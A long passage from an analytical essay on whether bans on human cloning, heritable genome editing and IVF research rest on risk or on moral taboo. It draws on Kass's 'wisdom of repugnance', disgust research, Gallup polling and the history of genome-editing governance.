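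That argument rests on a predicted harm that no permissible experiment could fully rule out. By the same reasoning, the first attempts at in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would also have been unethical, and the Council acknowledged that people had made similar arguments then. It replied that those attempts may have been unethical despite the fortunate results, and that IVF starts a natural process whereas cloning requires an unnatural reprogramming of the donor's DNA. The second reply gives a reason to expect more failures from cloning, but it doesn't show that animal research could never reduce the uncertainty to the level that doctors accept for other new treatments.

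The Council knew that safety might become "a vanishing objection" if someone tried cloning and succeeded. It therefore added objections to cloning itself, including that parents would be treating a child as a product of their design and that a mother would also be her daughter's twin. The members wrote that people can suffer an injustice "quite apart from any experienced harm". In *To Clone or Not to Clone*, published by the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, the Council's executive director praised the report because its case did not depend on the constantly changing state of the technology. But the members also granted that cloning might be morally defensible in exceptional cases, perhaps to avoid a genetic disease. They still wanted a rule without exceptions, partly because of the harm that exceptions might do.

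At least one prominent opponent of human cloning had changed his mind by then. The Washington Examiner's *Liberalism and Cloning* names the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe among the liberals who spoke against it in the 1970s. The Council quotes his later warning against bans on acts that merely "dare to defy 'nature' and tradition". No safety data had appeared in the meantime to explain the change. His later argument is about family forms such as surrogacy, which opponents had also called unnatural.

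### Better animal data, steady opinion

Some of the alarming evidence from 2002 has not held up. The Council cited Dolly's early arthritis, but researchers who re-examined her skeleton in 2017 found nothing unusual for a sheep of her age. In *Healthy Ageing of Cloned Sheep* (2016), Kevin Sinclair and colleagues studied 13 clones aged seven to nine, including four from Dolly's cell line, and found them mostly healthy. Companies now clone cattle, horses and pet dogs commercially.

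The Council had also pointed out that nobody had cloned a monkey. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai reported two macaques cloned by the method used for Dolly. The team had transferred 79 embryos, made with nuclei from a fetus, to 21 surrogate mothers. It also got two live births using nuclei from adult monkeys, but both infants soon died. In January 2024 Chinese researchers described a cloned rhesus monkey that had lived for more than two years. They had given the cloned embryo the outer layer of an ordinary one so that it would form a normal placenta. They had transferred 11 of 113 embryos and got one live birth.

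Scientists now know far more about why cloning fails and can get past one of the obstacles, but the results are still not safe enough for a human pregnancy. Cloning is therefore only a limited test of the report's main claim. The ban has lasted almost thirty years, but a purely risk-based ban would have lasted as long, because the Commission's condition has never been met. There has also been little pressure to lift the ban. Infertile couples have other options, and no group of researchers has pushed for cloning the way the leaders of a thousand funded projects pushed for looser rules on recombinant DNA.

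Public opinion gives better evidence. Gallup has asked Americans since 2001 whether cloning humans is morally acceptable, with a parallel question about animals.

| May of | Cloning humans acceptable (%) | Cloning animals acceptable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 7 | 31 |
| 2010 | 9 | 31 |
| 2015 | 15 | 34 |
| 2018 | 16 | 40 |
| 2023 | 12 | 34 |
| 2025 | 8 | 34 |
| 2026 | 9 | 27 |

Americans' acceptance of human cloning roughly doubled between 2001 and 2018, then fell almost to its original level. The peak came four months after news of the cloned macaques, but this may be a coincidence, since acceptance had already reached 15% in 2015. In 2026, 86% of respondents called human cloning morally wrong, compared with 88% in 2001. Over the same period, Americans became more accepting of most of the other behaviours Gallup asks about, according to its *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*.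 Acceptance of cloning is similarly low in both parties.

The test requires classifying a restriction before seeing how long it lasts, so the reasons people gave at the beginning also matter. In a Time/CNN poll of February 2001, summarised by Gallup, about a third of those who thought human cloning a bad idea cited their religious beliefs. Another 22% said it interferes with individuality, and the same share feared questionable uses. Only 14% said the technology is very dangerous. Most of the opposition therefore never depended on the hazard on which the Commission had based its case, and improvements in animal cloning gave these people little reason to change their minds. However, fear of misuse is still a concern about consequences, and people answering the question about moral acceptability are not asked to assume that cloning is safe.

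### Kass's argument, premise by premise

In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, Kass concedes that "revulsion is not an argument" and that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them. His first premise is that in crucial cases repugnance is nevertheless "the emotional expression of deep wisdom", which reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an adequate argument for the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of mutilating a corpse or eating human flesh. In his view, nobody thinks the horror is suspect just because the arguments for it fall short. He adds that explaining the wrongness of incest only by the genetic risks of inbreeding misses the point.

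The second premise is that revulsion at cloning belongs to this class. Kass writes that people recoil because they feel at once that cloning violates things they rightly hold dear, not because it is strange or new. He infers that widespread revulsion is "prima facie evidence", meaning evidence that stands until rebutted, and that those who would dismiss it as timidity or superstition bear the burden of argument. He then calls for a permanent legal ban, international if possible.

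Leon Kass also tries, at some length, to give reasons for part of the supposed wisdom of repugnance. He argues that a cloned child would have a set of genes that had "already lived", and that others would always compare her with the original. Cloning would turn begetting into manufacture, he says, because the parents would choose the child's whole genetic make-up. He also calls it despotic, because parents who select a known genotype expect the child to follow it, whereas ordinary parents accept whatever child arrives.

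The British moral philosopher Mary Midgley defended a more moderate view in *Biotechnology and Monstrosity* (2000), an essay on the "yuk factor". She denied that feeling and reason are opposed. She thought a strong moral feeling normally contains a thought, for example that someone is being treated as a thing, and that we should work out what the thought is and whether it is sound. Sometimes the feeling turns out to reflect only unfamiliarity. Midgley treats revulsion as a starting point for inquiry, while Kass also lets it settle the question when the inquiry is inconclusive.

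### Whether revulsion carries knowledge

The first premise is plausible in a weak form. People knew that cruelty was wrong before philosophers explained why, and most would trust that judgement over a theory that contradicted it. But Kass's examples don't all support him. Rape and murder are horrifying, but they also have victims, and the argument against them is easy to state. Whole societies have differed on the cases where revulsion is the only source of knowledge, such as eating the dead. Herodotus says that King Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and they said that nothing would. He then asked the Callatiae, who ate their dead, what payment would persuade them to burn them instead, and they cried out in horror.

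A defender of Kass could answer that both peoples were expressing the same wisdom, that the living owe respect to the dead. That seems right, but revulsion may show that people care about something important without showing that the act in front of them violates it. Someone who objects to burning a body or cloning a child still needs an argument, beyond the feeling itself, that the act is disrespectful.

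Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, made a more hostile case in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), where she discusses Kass directly. She argues that indignation involves the thought that someone has done wrong or harm, which others can examine, while disgust involves the thought that something will contaminate us. In her view, disgust originates in aversion to bodily waste, decay and reminders that we are animals, and people project it onto groups. She traces how majorities have described Jews, women, gay men and lower castes as slimy, smelly or unclean in order to keep them down. She concludes that disgust is too unreliable to be a reason for making an act illegal, except where the disgusting thing is itself a nuisance, such as sewage or a foul smell.

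Marriage between black and white Americans is the hardest historical case for Kass. In 1869 the Supreme Court of Georgia called such marriages unnatural and asserted that the children were generally sickly. In 1958, 4% of Americans polled approved of them, a lower share than Gallup has ever recorded for human cloning. By 2021, 94% approved. The earlier revulsion was widespread and immediate, and the people who felt it believed it protected the natural order of the family. Kass treats these same features as signs that the revulsion at cloning is wise.

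Kass's defenders reply that racial disgust served a hierarchy that benefited the people who felt it, while nobody obviously gains from disgust at cloning. They add that the opponents of cloning include believers and atheists, both American parties and governments that agree on little else, whereas many societies never shared the American horror of interracial marriage. These differences make the revulsion at cloning more credible, but a person could learn about them only from history and comparison, not from the feeling itself. Cloned children, if any were born, could also become a despised group. Kass calls cloning "pollution and perversion", and although one can condemn a way of making children without looking down on the child, the long mistreatment of children born outside marriage suggests that many people would not manage it.

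The second premise faces a further difficulty because some of the revulsion depends on a false picture of cloning. Kass lists what repels people, including crowds of look-alikes and the replacement of a dead child by an exact copy, but he himself explains that cloning does not produce exact copies. A clone would be a much younger identical twin who develops in a different womb and grows up in a different family and decade, and few people find twins repugnant. Kass replies that nobody plans natural twins and that neither grows up overshadowed by a life the other has already lived. He also points to an apparent inconsistency among defenders of cloning, who say that genes have little to do with identity but insist that nobody should be cloned without consent. One answer is that a man could also object if a clinic used his sperm without asking, even though the resulting child would be a different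 person.

With this reply, however, Kass's objection becomes one about parents' plans and expectations. That is a better objection, and it is partly a prediction about how parents would behave and how their children would feel. Kass's own record is also relevant, because he had earlier opposed IVF on similar grounds, but in this essay he accepts that IVF is a lesser matter and draws the line at cloning.

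### Disgust in the laboratory

Psychologists have studied whether people have reasons for condemning a harmless but repellent act. Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed 30 students for *Moral Dumbfounding* (2000), which they never formally published. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most students called this wrong. When they mentioned inbreeding or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many ran out of reasons but kept their verdict, which the researchers named moral dumbfounding. Haidt took this as evidence that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions and that people look for reasons afterwards.

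Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman challenged this in *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015). They asked participants whether they believed the siblings would come to no harm, and many did not. A person who doubts the story's assurances has a reason for disapproving, even if the interviewer refuses to count it. Once the researchers had accounted for these doubts and for people who thought incest wrong in principle, hardly anyone condemned the act without a reason. Later experiments by Cillian McHugh and colleagues still found some participants who admitted they could not justify their judgement, so the effect may be real but less common than Haidt supposed.

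Neither side's findings can show whether the judgement about Julie and Mark is correct. A follower of Kass could welcome dumbfounding as a case of knowledge that people can't justify by argument, and a critic could call it prejudice. Royzman's result matters more for classifying restrictions. People who say that cloning would be wrong even if it were safe may not believe that it would be safe, much as some respondents in the survey on AI and jobs may have doubted that the imagined therapist would be perfect. Some of what looks like a taboo could then be a stubborn belief about risk, which evidence might eventually change.

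Another group of experiments tested whether disgust causes moral condemnation, and together they provide little evidence that it does. Researchers had people judge misdeeds while sitting near a bad smell or at a filthy desk, or after watching a disgusting film. Early studies reported harsher verdicts, which would suggest that revulsion is a poor moral guide. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 such studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (2015). The average effect was very small, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it disappeared when they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Tastes and smells seemed to have larger effects, but when several laboratories later repeated a prominent study that used a bitter drink, they found no effect.

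People therefore don't seem to condemn things merely because they happen to feel sick, which removes one quick argument against Kass. But the experiments don't support him either, because they used disgust from an unrelated source, while he is concerned with disgust at the act itself. They also don't rule out that revulsion at cloning follows from a belief that cloning is wrong. In that case the revulsion would be evidence only that people hold the belief, which we already know from polls, and not separate evidence that the belief is true.

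### What repugnance can support

Revulsion is at least a good reason to examine a practice more closely. Asking what a widespread feeling is about takes little effort, and in the case of cloning it led Kass and the Council to an objection about parental control that the Commission had left for later when it discussed safety.

Repugnance can sometimes also support a presumption against an activity, so that it waits until its advocates have answered the objection. The presumption is stronger when people who disagree about most things share the repugnance, when they still feel it after they understand the facts, and when waiting does little harm. Cloning meets the first condition and mostly meets the third, since few people need it to have a healthy child. There is little evidence on the second, because the polls did not first explain to respondents what a clone is. A presumption also has to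 be open to rebuttal. Kass allows that a ban might prove to be a mistake, and he invites advocates to show "what great social or medical good" only cloning could provide. Yet he also holds that manufacturing children is dehumanising "no matter how good the product", so it is unclear whether any benefit could count.

Repugnance alone cannot justify a permanent ban. Kass argues that widespread horror reveals a wrong and that doubters must prove otherwise, but a Georgia judge in 1869 could have made the same argument equally well, and the feeling itself gives us no way to distinguish the two cases. The present prohibitions can be justified without it, because one healthy monkey from 113 embryos is reason enough not to try the technique on a child. If monkeys could one day be cloned as safely as they breed, legislators who wanted to keep the ban would have to argue that choosing a child's entire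 genome wrongs the child. The later parts of Kass's essay contain arguments for that claim, which opponents could answer.

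## Heritable genome editing: safety and consent as separate conditions

Cloning would determine a child's whole genome. Heritable genome editing would change only a small part of the genome, perhaps one letter of DNA in about three billion, but the child would carry that change in every cell. Doctors already edit the genes of living patients, for example to treat sickle cell disease, but those edits are somatic, meaning they affect body cells and are not passed on to the patient's children.

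People have restricted heritable genome editing both because it might harm the child and because they doubt that anyone should redesign descendants. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit addressed both concerns by saying that, before anyone used it, scientists should resolve the safety problems and society should broadly agree to its use.

### Why an edited embryo is hard to check

The editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 consists of a protein that cuts DNA and a guide molecule that leads it to a chosen sequence. Scientists try to make the cell copy in a corrected sequence as it repairs the cut. Sometimes the protein also cuts elsewhere, which causes an off-target change. Even when it cuts in the right place, the repair sometimes deletes DNA, or the cell loses the whole chromosome. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites a 2020 study in which nearly nine in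 ten cells showed evidence of off-target edits. Unlike an error in a patient's liver, which stays there, an error in an embryo could reach every organ and the child's own children.

Mosaicism is harder to detect. An embryo's cells divide quickly, and the tool may edit some and miss others, so the child grows from a mixture of edited and unedited cells. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing before transferring the embryo to the womb. Even if those cells carry the right edit, the rest may not. In 2020 an international commission of the US academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society found it "difficult to envision" a method of checking every cell.

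Base editing, a newer tool, changes one letter of DNA without breaking both strands. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Katie Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used it on human embryos donated for research. Kathy Niakan's team at the University of Cambridge studied what the gene NANOG does in early development, and Dietrich Egli's team at Columbia University edited two genes that researchers had already targeted in somatic editing. Both teams found a lower risk of chromosome damage than with the older tool, but they also found off-target changes and mosaic embryos.

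### From a treaty to two conditions

The Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine, which the 1998 cloning protocol supplements, opened for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Article 13 allows people to modify the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to change the genome of any descendants. It makes no exception for safe techniques. The Council's explanatory report describes the deliberate production of people with chosen characteristics as the ultimate fear. Better editing would make that easier to do.

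However, the treaty requires a committee to re-examine it as science develops. In 2021 the committee re-examined Article 13 and concluded that the conditions for changing it were not met. UNESCO's 1997 declaration was also tentative about editing. It called reproductive cloning contrary to human dignity, but said only that germline interventions "could be". The objection to editing was therefore less settled from the start than the objection to cloning.

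The 2015 summit met in Washington that December. David Baltimore, who had kept the alteration of human beings off the agenda at Asilomar, chaired the organising committee. The committee wrote that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". It wanted the question revisited regularly. (The signatories of a 2025 statement against developing superintelligent AI chose a similar pair of conditions.)

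In February 2017 the US academies concluded that trials could one day be permissible to prevent serious disease, though not for enhancement. R. Alta Charo, who co-chaired their committee, said that editing "might be safe enough to try in the future", according to KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017). The committee wanted strict oversight and continuing public involvement, but it did not require broad societal consensus before a trial. KEDT says the conclusion countered "a long-standing taboo", which it attributes partly to fear that mistakes could create new inherited diseases, a concern about risk that evidence could address.

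In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already keep him from passing it on by washing his sperm, so the girls bore the risks of editing for little medical benefit. A Chinese court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. He had met neither of the 2015 conditions, so it is unclear from the worldwide condemnation which one mattered more to his critics. The organisers of the second summit, which met in Hong Kong the week of his announcement, called his conduct irresponsible, but wrote in the same statement that it was time to define a responsible path towards clinical trials.

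In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable genome editing of perhaps five years, rather than a permanent ban. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, showed that the use was justified and found broad consensus among its own people. Baltimore opposed the call, partly because he thought a moratorium would make people's views harder to change.

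In 2020 the international commission proposed restricting early uses to serious single-gene diseases, in couples with little or no other chance of having an unaffected child of their own. It left each country to decide whether to allow them after an extensive public dialogue. This requirement is weaker than consensus, since people can hold a dialogue and still disagree. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers said that nobody had established safety, "nor has societal discussion and policy debate been concluded", as Undark quotes them. Between 2015 and 2023 the experts kept the safety condition equally strict but relaxed the social one.

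### What the law forbids

The philosopher Françoise Baylis, another signatory of the 2019 call, and three colleagues surveyed 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found relevant policies in 96. Seventy-five countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. The survey counted guidelines and treaties as well as statutes, so the figure of 75 overstates how many countries could prosecute someone like He.

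In the United States, Congress blocks heritable editing through a rider, a paragraph it attaches to the annual law funding the FDA. The FDA may not use its funds to consider a trial in which someone creates or modifies a human embryo to carry a heritable change, and no such trial may go ahead. Reardon (2015), in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*, traces the rider to a House bill of June 2015. The same bill would have had a committee that included religious experts review a report on embryos with three genetic parents.

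Congress has renewed the rider every year for about a decade. The House kept it as Section 734 of the fiscal year 2027 funding bill it passed in June 2026 (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*, 2026). By late November, the Senate had not passed any of its own funding bills (Akin, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*, 2026). The government was running until 11 December on a stopgap law, which continues existing funding and authority (Mondaq, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*). Stopgap laws normally also carry over the previous year's restrictions, so the rider almost certainly still applied, but Congress had not yet settled what would follow.

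The rider does not specify any conditions for lifting the restriction. It lapses each year unless Congress renews it. The cloning ban proposed by the National Bioethics Advisory Commission would also have expired, but the rider doesn't require anyone to review the evidence first. It also prevents the FDA from telling a company what evidence would be enough. A House subcommittee dropped the rider in May 2019, but the full committee restored it within two weeks. Benjamin Hurlbut, the historian who criticised Asilomar, told Undark that the rider has "held a line" while people discuss whether the pause should become permanent.

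### A ten-year moratorium and three start-ups

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy (ISCT), the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They reaffirmed the call that November in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*. Before anyone edits an embryo for a pregnancy, they want safety data from several generations of monkeys or other primates, a compelling medical justification and robust governance. In August 2026 Smith and Hunt repeated the demand under their own names in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* and added that society must reach a consensus.

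Ten years is an odd length for a moratorium with these reasons. The three bodies estimated that the safety research would take "much more than a decade". They also call heritable editing "ethically indefensible", and if it is indefensible now, it is hard to see why that would change in 2035. Their field also has an interest in the matter, because a scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in somatic treatments. They acknowledge this openly, and the concern is reasonable, but it would justify caution even about a safe technique.

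The November statement responded to news of companies that wanted to edit embryos, including three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio. BioNews reported Manhattan Genomics' argument that an American ban would only push research to countries with less oversight. Neither Manhattan Genomics nor Preventive had disclosed which diseases it would target, according to *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (Palmgren, 2025). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering work in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries whose bans have exceptions in the survey by Baylis and her colleagues.

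Two of the three companies have since closed. A news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict, and says Bootstrap Bio closed in late 2025. Cathy Tie, co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, says her company shut down in March 2026 because its founders fell out. She has started another, Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States. Neither company closed because of new evidence that editing is dangerous, although a rider that blocks every American trial probably made it harder to raise money.

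### Which objections better editing would answer

If biologists could make the intended change in every cell of an embryo and nowhere else, that would answer the objections about off-target changes and mosaicism, provided anyone could prove it. Laurie Zoloth, a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago, told Hunt that there is no way to test a pregnancy without "an actual pregnancy and a child". The President's Council on Bioethics had made the same argument about cloning. Biologists can look for errors in donated embryos and in animals, but they would learn about effects that appear at age 50 only from edited people who had lived that long.

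Precise editing would partly answer the objection that hardly anyone needs it. Most couples at risk can already have embryos tested during IVF and choose an unaffected one. Testing doesn't help when every embryo will inherit the disease, as when both parents have the same recessive condition. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. The 2020 commission estimated that there might be up to 200 couples in India certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassemia, and potentially thousands in sub-Saharan Africa whose embryos would all carry sickle cell mutations.

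More couples could have a reason to use editing if it were safe. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, would eventually offer it to women who produce only three or four eggs per cycle, too few to discard the affected embryos. But leading methods inject the editor before anyone can test the embryo, so the clinic would have to edit healthy embryos as well. That would be hard to defend while editing is risky, but much easier if it did no harm. Other couples would still have alternatives, including donated eggs or sperm and adoption.

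Some enthusiasts agree with the critics that the medical need is small. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, California, the biotech founder Max Berry showed a slide that read "Germline Genetic Modification is Only for Enhancement". He suggested that parents might want taller or smarter children. Scientists doubt that editing a few genes could do much for intelligence, which depends on many genes and on upbringing. Still, opponents of eugenics fear plans like Berry's, and every improvement in precision makes them more feasible. The Center for Genetics and Society (2026) argues that medical uses are so close to "on-demand genetic designs" that regulation could not keep them apart.

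The objection from eugenics is nevertheless partly about consequences. Hurlbut expects many parents to use editing reluctantly, and gives the example of a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and feels obliged to change a child's skin colour. Others predict that rich families would buy biological advantages for their descendants. Evidence about prices, laws and parents' behaviour could support or weaken these predictions, though evidence about embryos could not. Someone who thinks it wrong to rank human lives by their genes has a different objection, which fair access would not answer.

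Descendants cannot consent to an edit, however accurate it is, but they also cannot consent to the rest of their genes or to their parents' decision to have children late in life. Lack of consent is most convincing as an objection when the edit exposes descendants to danger or serves their parents' tastes. If an edit safely replaced a mutation that kills infants with the version most people carry, it is hard to see what a grandchild could object to. A critic may reply that deliberately designing a person differs from leaving the genes to chance, as the Council of Europe held about cloning. That objection rests on human dignity, so laboratory results could not answer it.

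### Who could declare a consensus

"Broad societal consensus" cannot mean unanimity, because a single dissenter could then block a treatment forever. A majority in an opinion poll seems too weak a standard, and polls on this subject are hard to interpret. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. In 16 of those countries, majorities also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology, even though the treatment would require such research. Investors in embryo editing have publicised only the favourable result.

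The DNA Dialogues consortium, a Dutch group that organises public discussions, reviewed a decade of such studies in 2024. The participants tended to be white and highly educated, and researchers often asked whether they approved of a use but not what values their answers were based on. Two people may both approve of editing for "serious disease" and disagree about whether deafness is one. The 2015 wording reduces this problem a little because it calls for agreement on a proposed application, and a country might agree about Tay-Sachs disease, which kills young children, while remaining divided about everything else.

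In May 2024, South Africa's national guidelines on research ethics included a section suggesting that heritable editing could be justified for a compelling medical reason, although the National Health Act already prohibited manipulating embryos for reproduction. BioNews reports that after criticism at home and abroad, the National Health Research Ethics Council removed the section and promised further consultation.

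The most workable body to decide whether society agrees is probably a national legislature that votes on a specific use after organised public discussion, as the British Parliament did for mitochondrial donation. The 2019 call also left the judgement to national authorities. A narrow vote could authorise a trial without showing consensus, but voters would at least know whom to hold responsible. The vote would not bind other countries, and edited people would have children with people from countries that had refused to allow editing. Until someone has the authority to declare that society agrees, opponents can say that the discussion is unfinished, and a company can cite a poll as evidence of agreement.

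### How the germline boundary weakened

In *The Human Gene Editing Debate* (2020), the sociologist John Evans describes a slippery slope from treating the sick to a society that designs its children. For decades, participants in the debate relied on the line between somatic and germline changes to stop the slide. The line was clear because an edit either passes to descendants or it doesn't. In the mid-1980s, the same NIH committee that had loosened the recombinant DNA rules announced that it would consider somatic gene therapy but would not "at present" entertain proposals for germline changes.

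The barrier was also easy to defend while nobody could edit an embryo reliably. After CRISPR arrived, keeping it meant denying a possible treatment to identifiable couples, and scientists and bioethicists abandoned it, according to Evans. The US academies proposed drawing the line between disease and enhancement instead. Evans doubts that this line will hold as well as the earlier barrier did, because it is vague. An edit to prevent muscular dystrophy might also make a healthy person stronger, and George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told KEDT in 2017 that the academies' report could cover much that people consider enhancement.

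Evans had already argued in *Playing God?* (2002) that government advisory commissions narrowed the debate on genetic engineering from the goals people should pursue to the safety and fairness of the means. If he is right, experts relaxed the germline rule partly because they had stopped asking the questions it rested on. The prohibition weakened among experts as the technique became more feasible, which is evidence that moral restrictions are not immune to technical progress. But the phrase "at present" suggests that some of those experts had only ever regarded the prohibition as a precaution. Most national prohibitions have not changed, and the public's objections may always have differed from the experts'.

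Heritable editing is therefore restricted on grounds of both risk and taboo. Article 13 is closest to a taboo, the 2020 commission's requirements are mostly risk rules that depend on data not yet available, and the 2015 statement combines the two. The decisive test would be whether the laws survive evidence that editing is safe, and nobody has yet produced that evidence.

The 2026 base-editing results give an early indication of who might change position. Amander Clark, a developmental biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Hunt that six years earlier she had thought editing human embryos "a non-starter" and that the new work restores the possibility. Zoloth thinks safety alone justifies keeping the ban on clinical use for now, but she also has deeper objections to designing children that she would still hold if editing were safe. The three gene therapy bodies have already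 said that "ethical and governance concerns would remain" even after the monkey studies they ask for.

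## In vitro fertilisation and mitochondrial donation: moral objections that lost their hold

IVF has produced millions of healthy children, and its opponents have had to respond to that evidence. Nobody knows how opponents of edited babies would respond to proof of safety. In IVF, a doctor takes eggs from a woman's ovaries, fertilises them with sperm in a laboratory dish and places an embryo in her womb. The British physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe worked on the method for about ten years before the birth of Louise Brown, the first "test-tube baby", on 25 July 1978.

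### The objections before there were any children

Leon Kass, who later cited repugnance as a reason to oppose cloning, criticised the work in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1971. Paul Ramsey, a professor of religion at Princeton, also criticised it in another medical journal in 1972. They worried, among other things, that handling an egg and embryo in the laboratory might produce a damaged child, who could not have consented to the experiment. Many doctors shared this worry and wanted more animal research first.

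Ramsey's version was stricter. In *On In Vitro Fertilization*, testimony that a federal ethics board published in 1979, he said that the possibility of a damaged child could not be removed and that the United States should allow IVF "not now, not ever". His objection was about risk, but no animal study could have answered it. The President's Council on Bioethics later argued against cloning in the same way.

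Other objections did not depend on the child's health. Ramsey thought IVF was an assault on marriage and the family. He expected it to lead to surrogate mothers with "wombs-for-hire", to parents designing their descendants and eventually to pregnancy outside the body. Pope Pius XII had already rejected IVF as immoral in 1956. The Catholic Church holds that IVF wrongly separates having children from the act of love between husband and wife, as Our Sunday Visitor's *Gallup poll* explains. The Catholic ethicists André Hellegers and Richard McCormick pointed out that about 200 embryos had died after transfer before Steptoe and Edwards succeeded. They thought that people who are unsure what an embryo is should give it the benefit of the doubt.

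LeRoy Walters surveyed the ethical literature on in vitro fertilisation for the appendix to the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). He ranked twelve issues by how often writers raised them. Risk to the child came first, the moral status of the embryo second, and the unnaturalness of laboratory reproduction ninth. The published debate was therefore mostly about risks and embryos, although how often people mention an objection doesn't show how much it matters to them.

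### Public opinion in 1978 and since

People often cite IVF as a taboo that collapsed. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* contrasts a 1969 Harris poll, in which most Americans thought test-tube babies were "against God's will", with the approval that followed Louise Brown's birth in 1978. But Weber's *Pandora's Baby* quotes a passage from Robin Marantz Henig's book of the same name, according to which the 1969 finding also covered artificial insemination and surrogate motherhood. Weber calls the 1978 survey "the same poll", but Gallup conducted it and asked a different question, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the change in opinion. A commentary from the Center for Genetics and Society complains that defenders of cloning and designer babies have rewritten the history of 1978, when the first reaction was largely joy.

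Gallup interviewed Americans between 4 and 7 August 1978, less than two weeks after the birth. The interviewers explained that some people thought the operation "not natural" and that others favoured it because it let a husband and wife have a child they could not otherwise have. Sixty percent favoured it and 27% opposed it. Catholics favoured it by 56% to 32%, despite their Church's teaching. Of all respondents, 53% said they would use it if they needed to.

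The pollster Louis Harris surveyed 1,501 American women over almost the same days and asked more detailed questions. He found that 52% approved of the procedure and 24% disapproved, but 63% would have prohibited it until further tests showed its effect on birth defects. Later births could therefore meet most respondents' condition for lifting a ban. Asked why they disapproved, 47% of the women who did so (about 11% of the whole sample) called the procedure unnatural, and another 30% gave moral or religious reasons.

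In Australia, support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, a review of polls. In May 2024, 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable and 10% called it morally wrong, according to Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*. That 10% is close to the share of women who called IVF unnatural in Harris's 1978 poll. The match could be a coincidence, since the questions differed and Harris asked only women. But it suggests that much of IVF's later support came from people who had been undecided or worried about birth defects, and that fewer people with a settled moral objection changed their minds than the usual account implies.

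### The embryo and the funding freeze

The US government restricted funding for IVF research, but no federal law prohibited IVF treatment. Draft federal rules of 1973 proposed a moratorium on the research until scientists had shown, as far as possible, that IVF was safe in other primates. The final rules of 1975 dropped the moratorium but left decisions on IVF to an Ethics Advisory Board, and new federal grants for IVF research stopped that August. Time's *HEW panel urges lifting of U.S. ban on IVF research* attributes the freeze to moral qualms about tampering with reproduction and to the dispute over abortion.

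In 1979 the board found IVF research "ethically acceptable", by which it meant controversial but defensible, Christianity Today reported. Federal funding still did not follow. Time's *The New Origins of Life* reported in the mid-1980s that four successive health secretaries had refused to deal with the issue, although federal grants paid for 85% of American biomedical research. Private clinics went ahead without federal money. Since 1996 Congress has included a ban on funding research that destroys embryos in its annual spending laws. The public had accepted IVF long before, but this restriction survived because it protects embryos, and the health of children born through IVF is not evidence about how embryos should be treated.

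The same dispute returned in February 2024, when the Supreme Court of Alabama ruled that embryos count as children under state law. Clinics stopped offering IVF because they feared liability if embryos died. Within weeks the legislature passed a law that protected providers without deciding whether a frozen embryo is a child, and the clinics resumed treatment.

Clinics commonly create more embryos than they use, and Americans are divided over whether it is morally acceptable to destroy the frozen embryos left over from IVF. Gallup found that 49% considered it acceptable and 43% did not. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024), a quarter of adults would make destroying them illegal, about a third opposed such a law and four in ten had no preference. The Catholic Church still objects to IVF as a whole, but moral criticism is not confined to Catholics. Illinois Baptist reported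 that Southern Baptists considered a resolution critical of IVF in summer 2024.

### How mitochondrial donation changes descendants

Mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, have 37 genes of their own, which a child inherits only from the mother. Harmful mutations in these genes cause diseases that affect about one in 5,000 births and can kill within days. Embryo testing lets some women choose an embryo with few mutations, but it does not work when all of a woman's eggs carry many, as the biologist Mary Herbert explains in Live Science's *8 babies spared from potentially deadly inherited diseases*.

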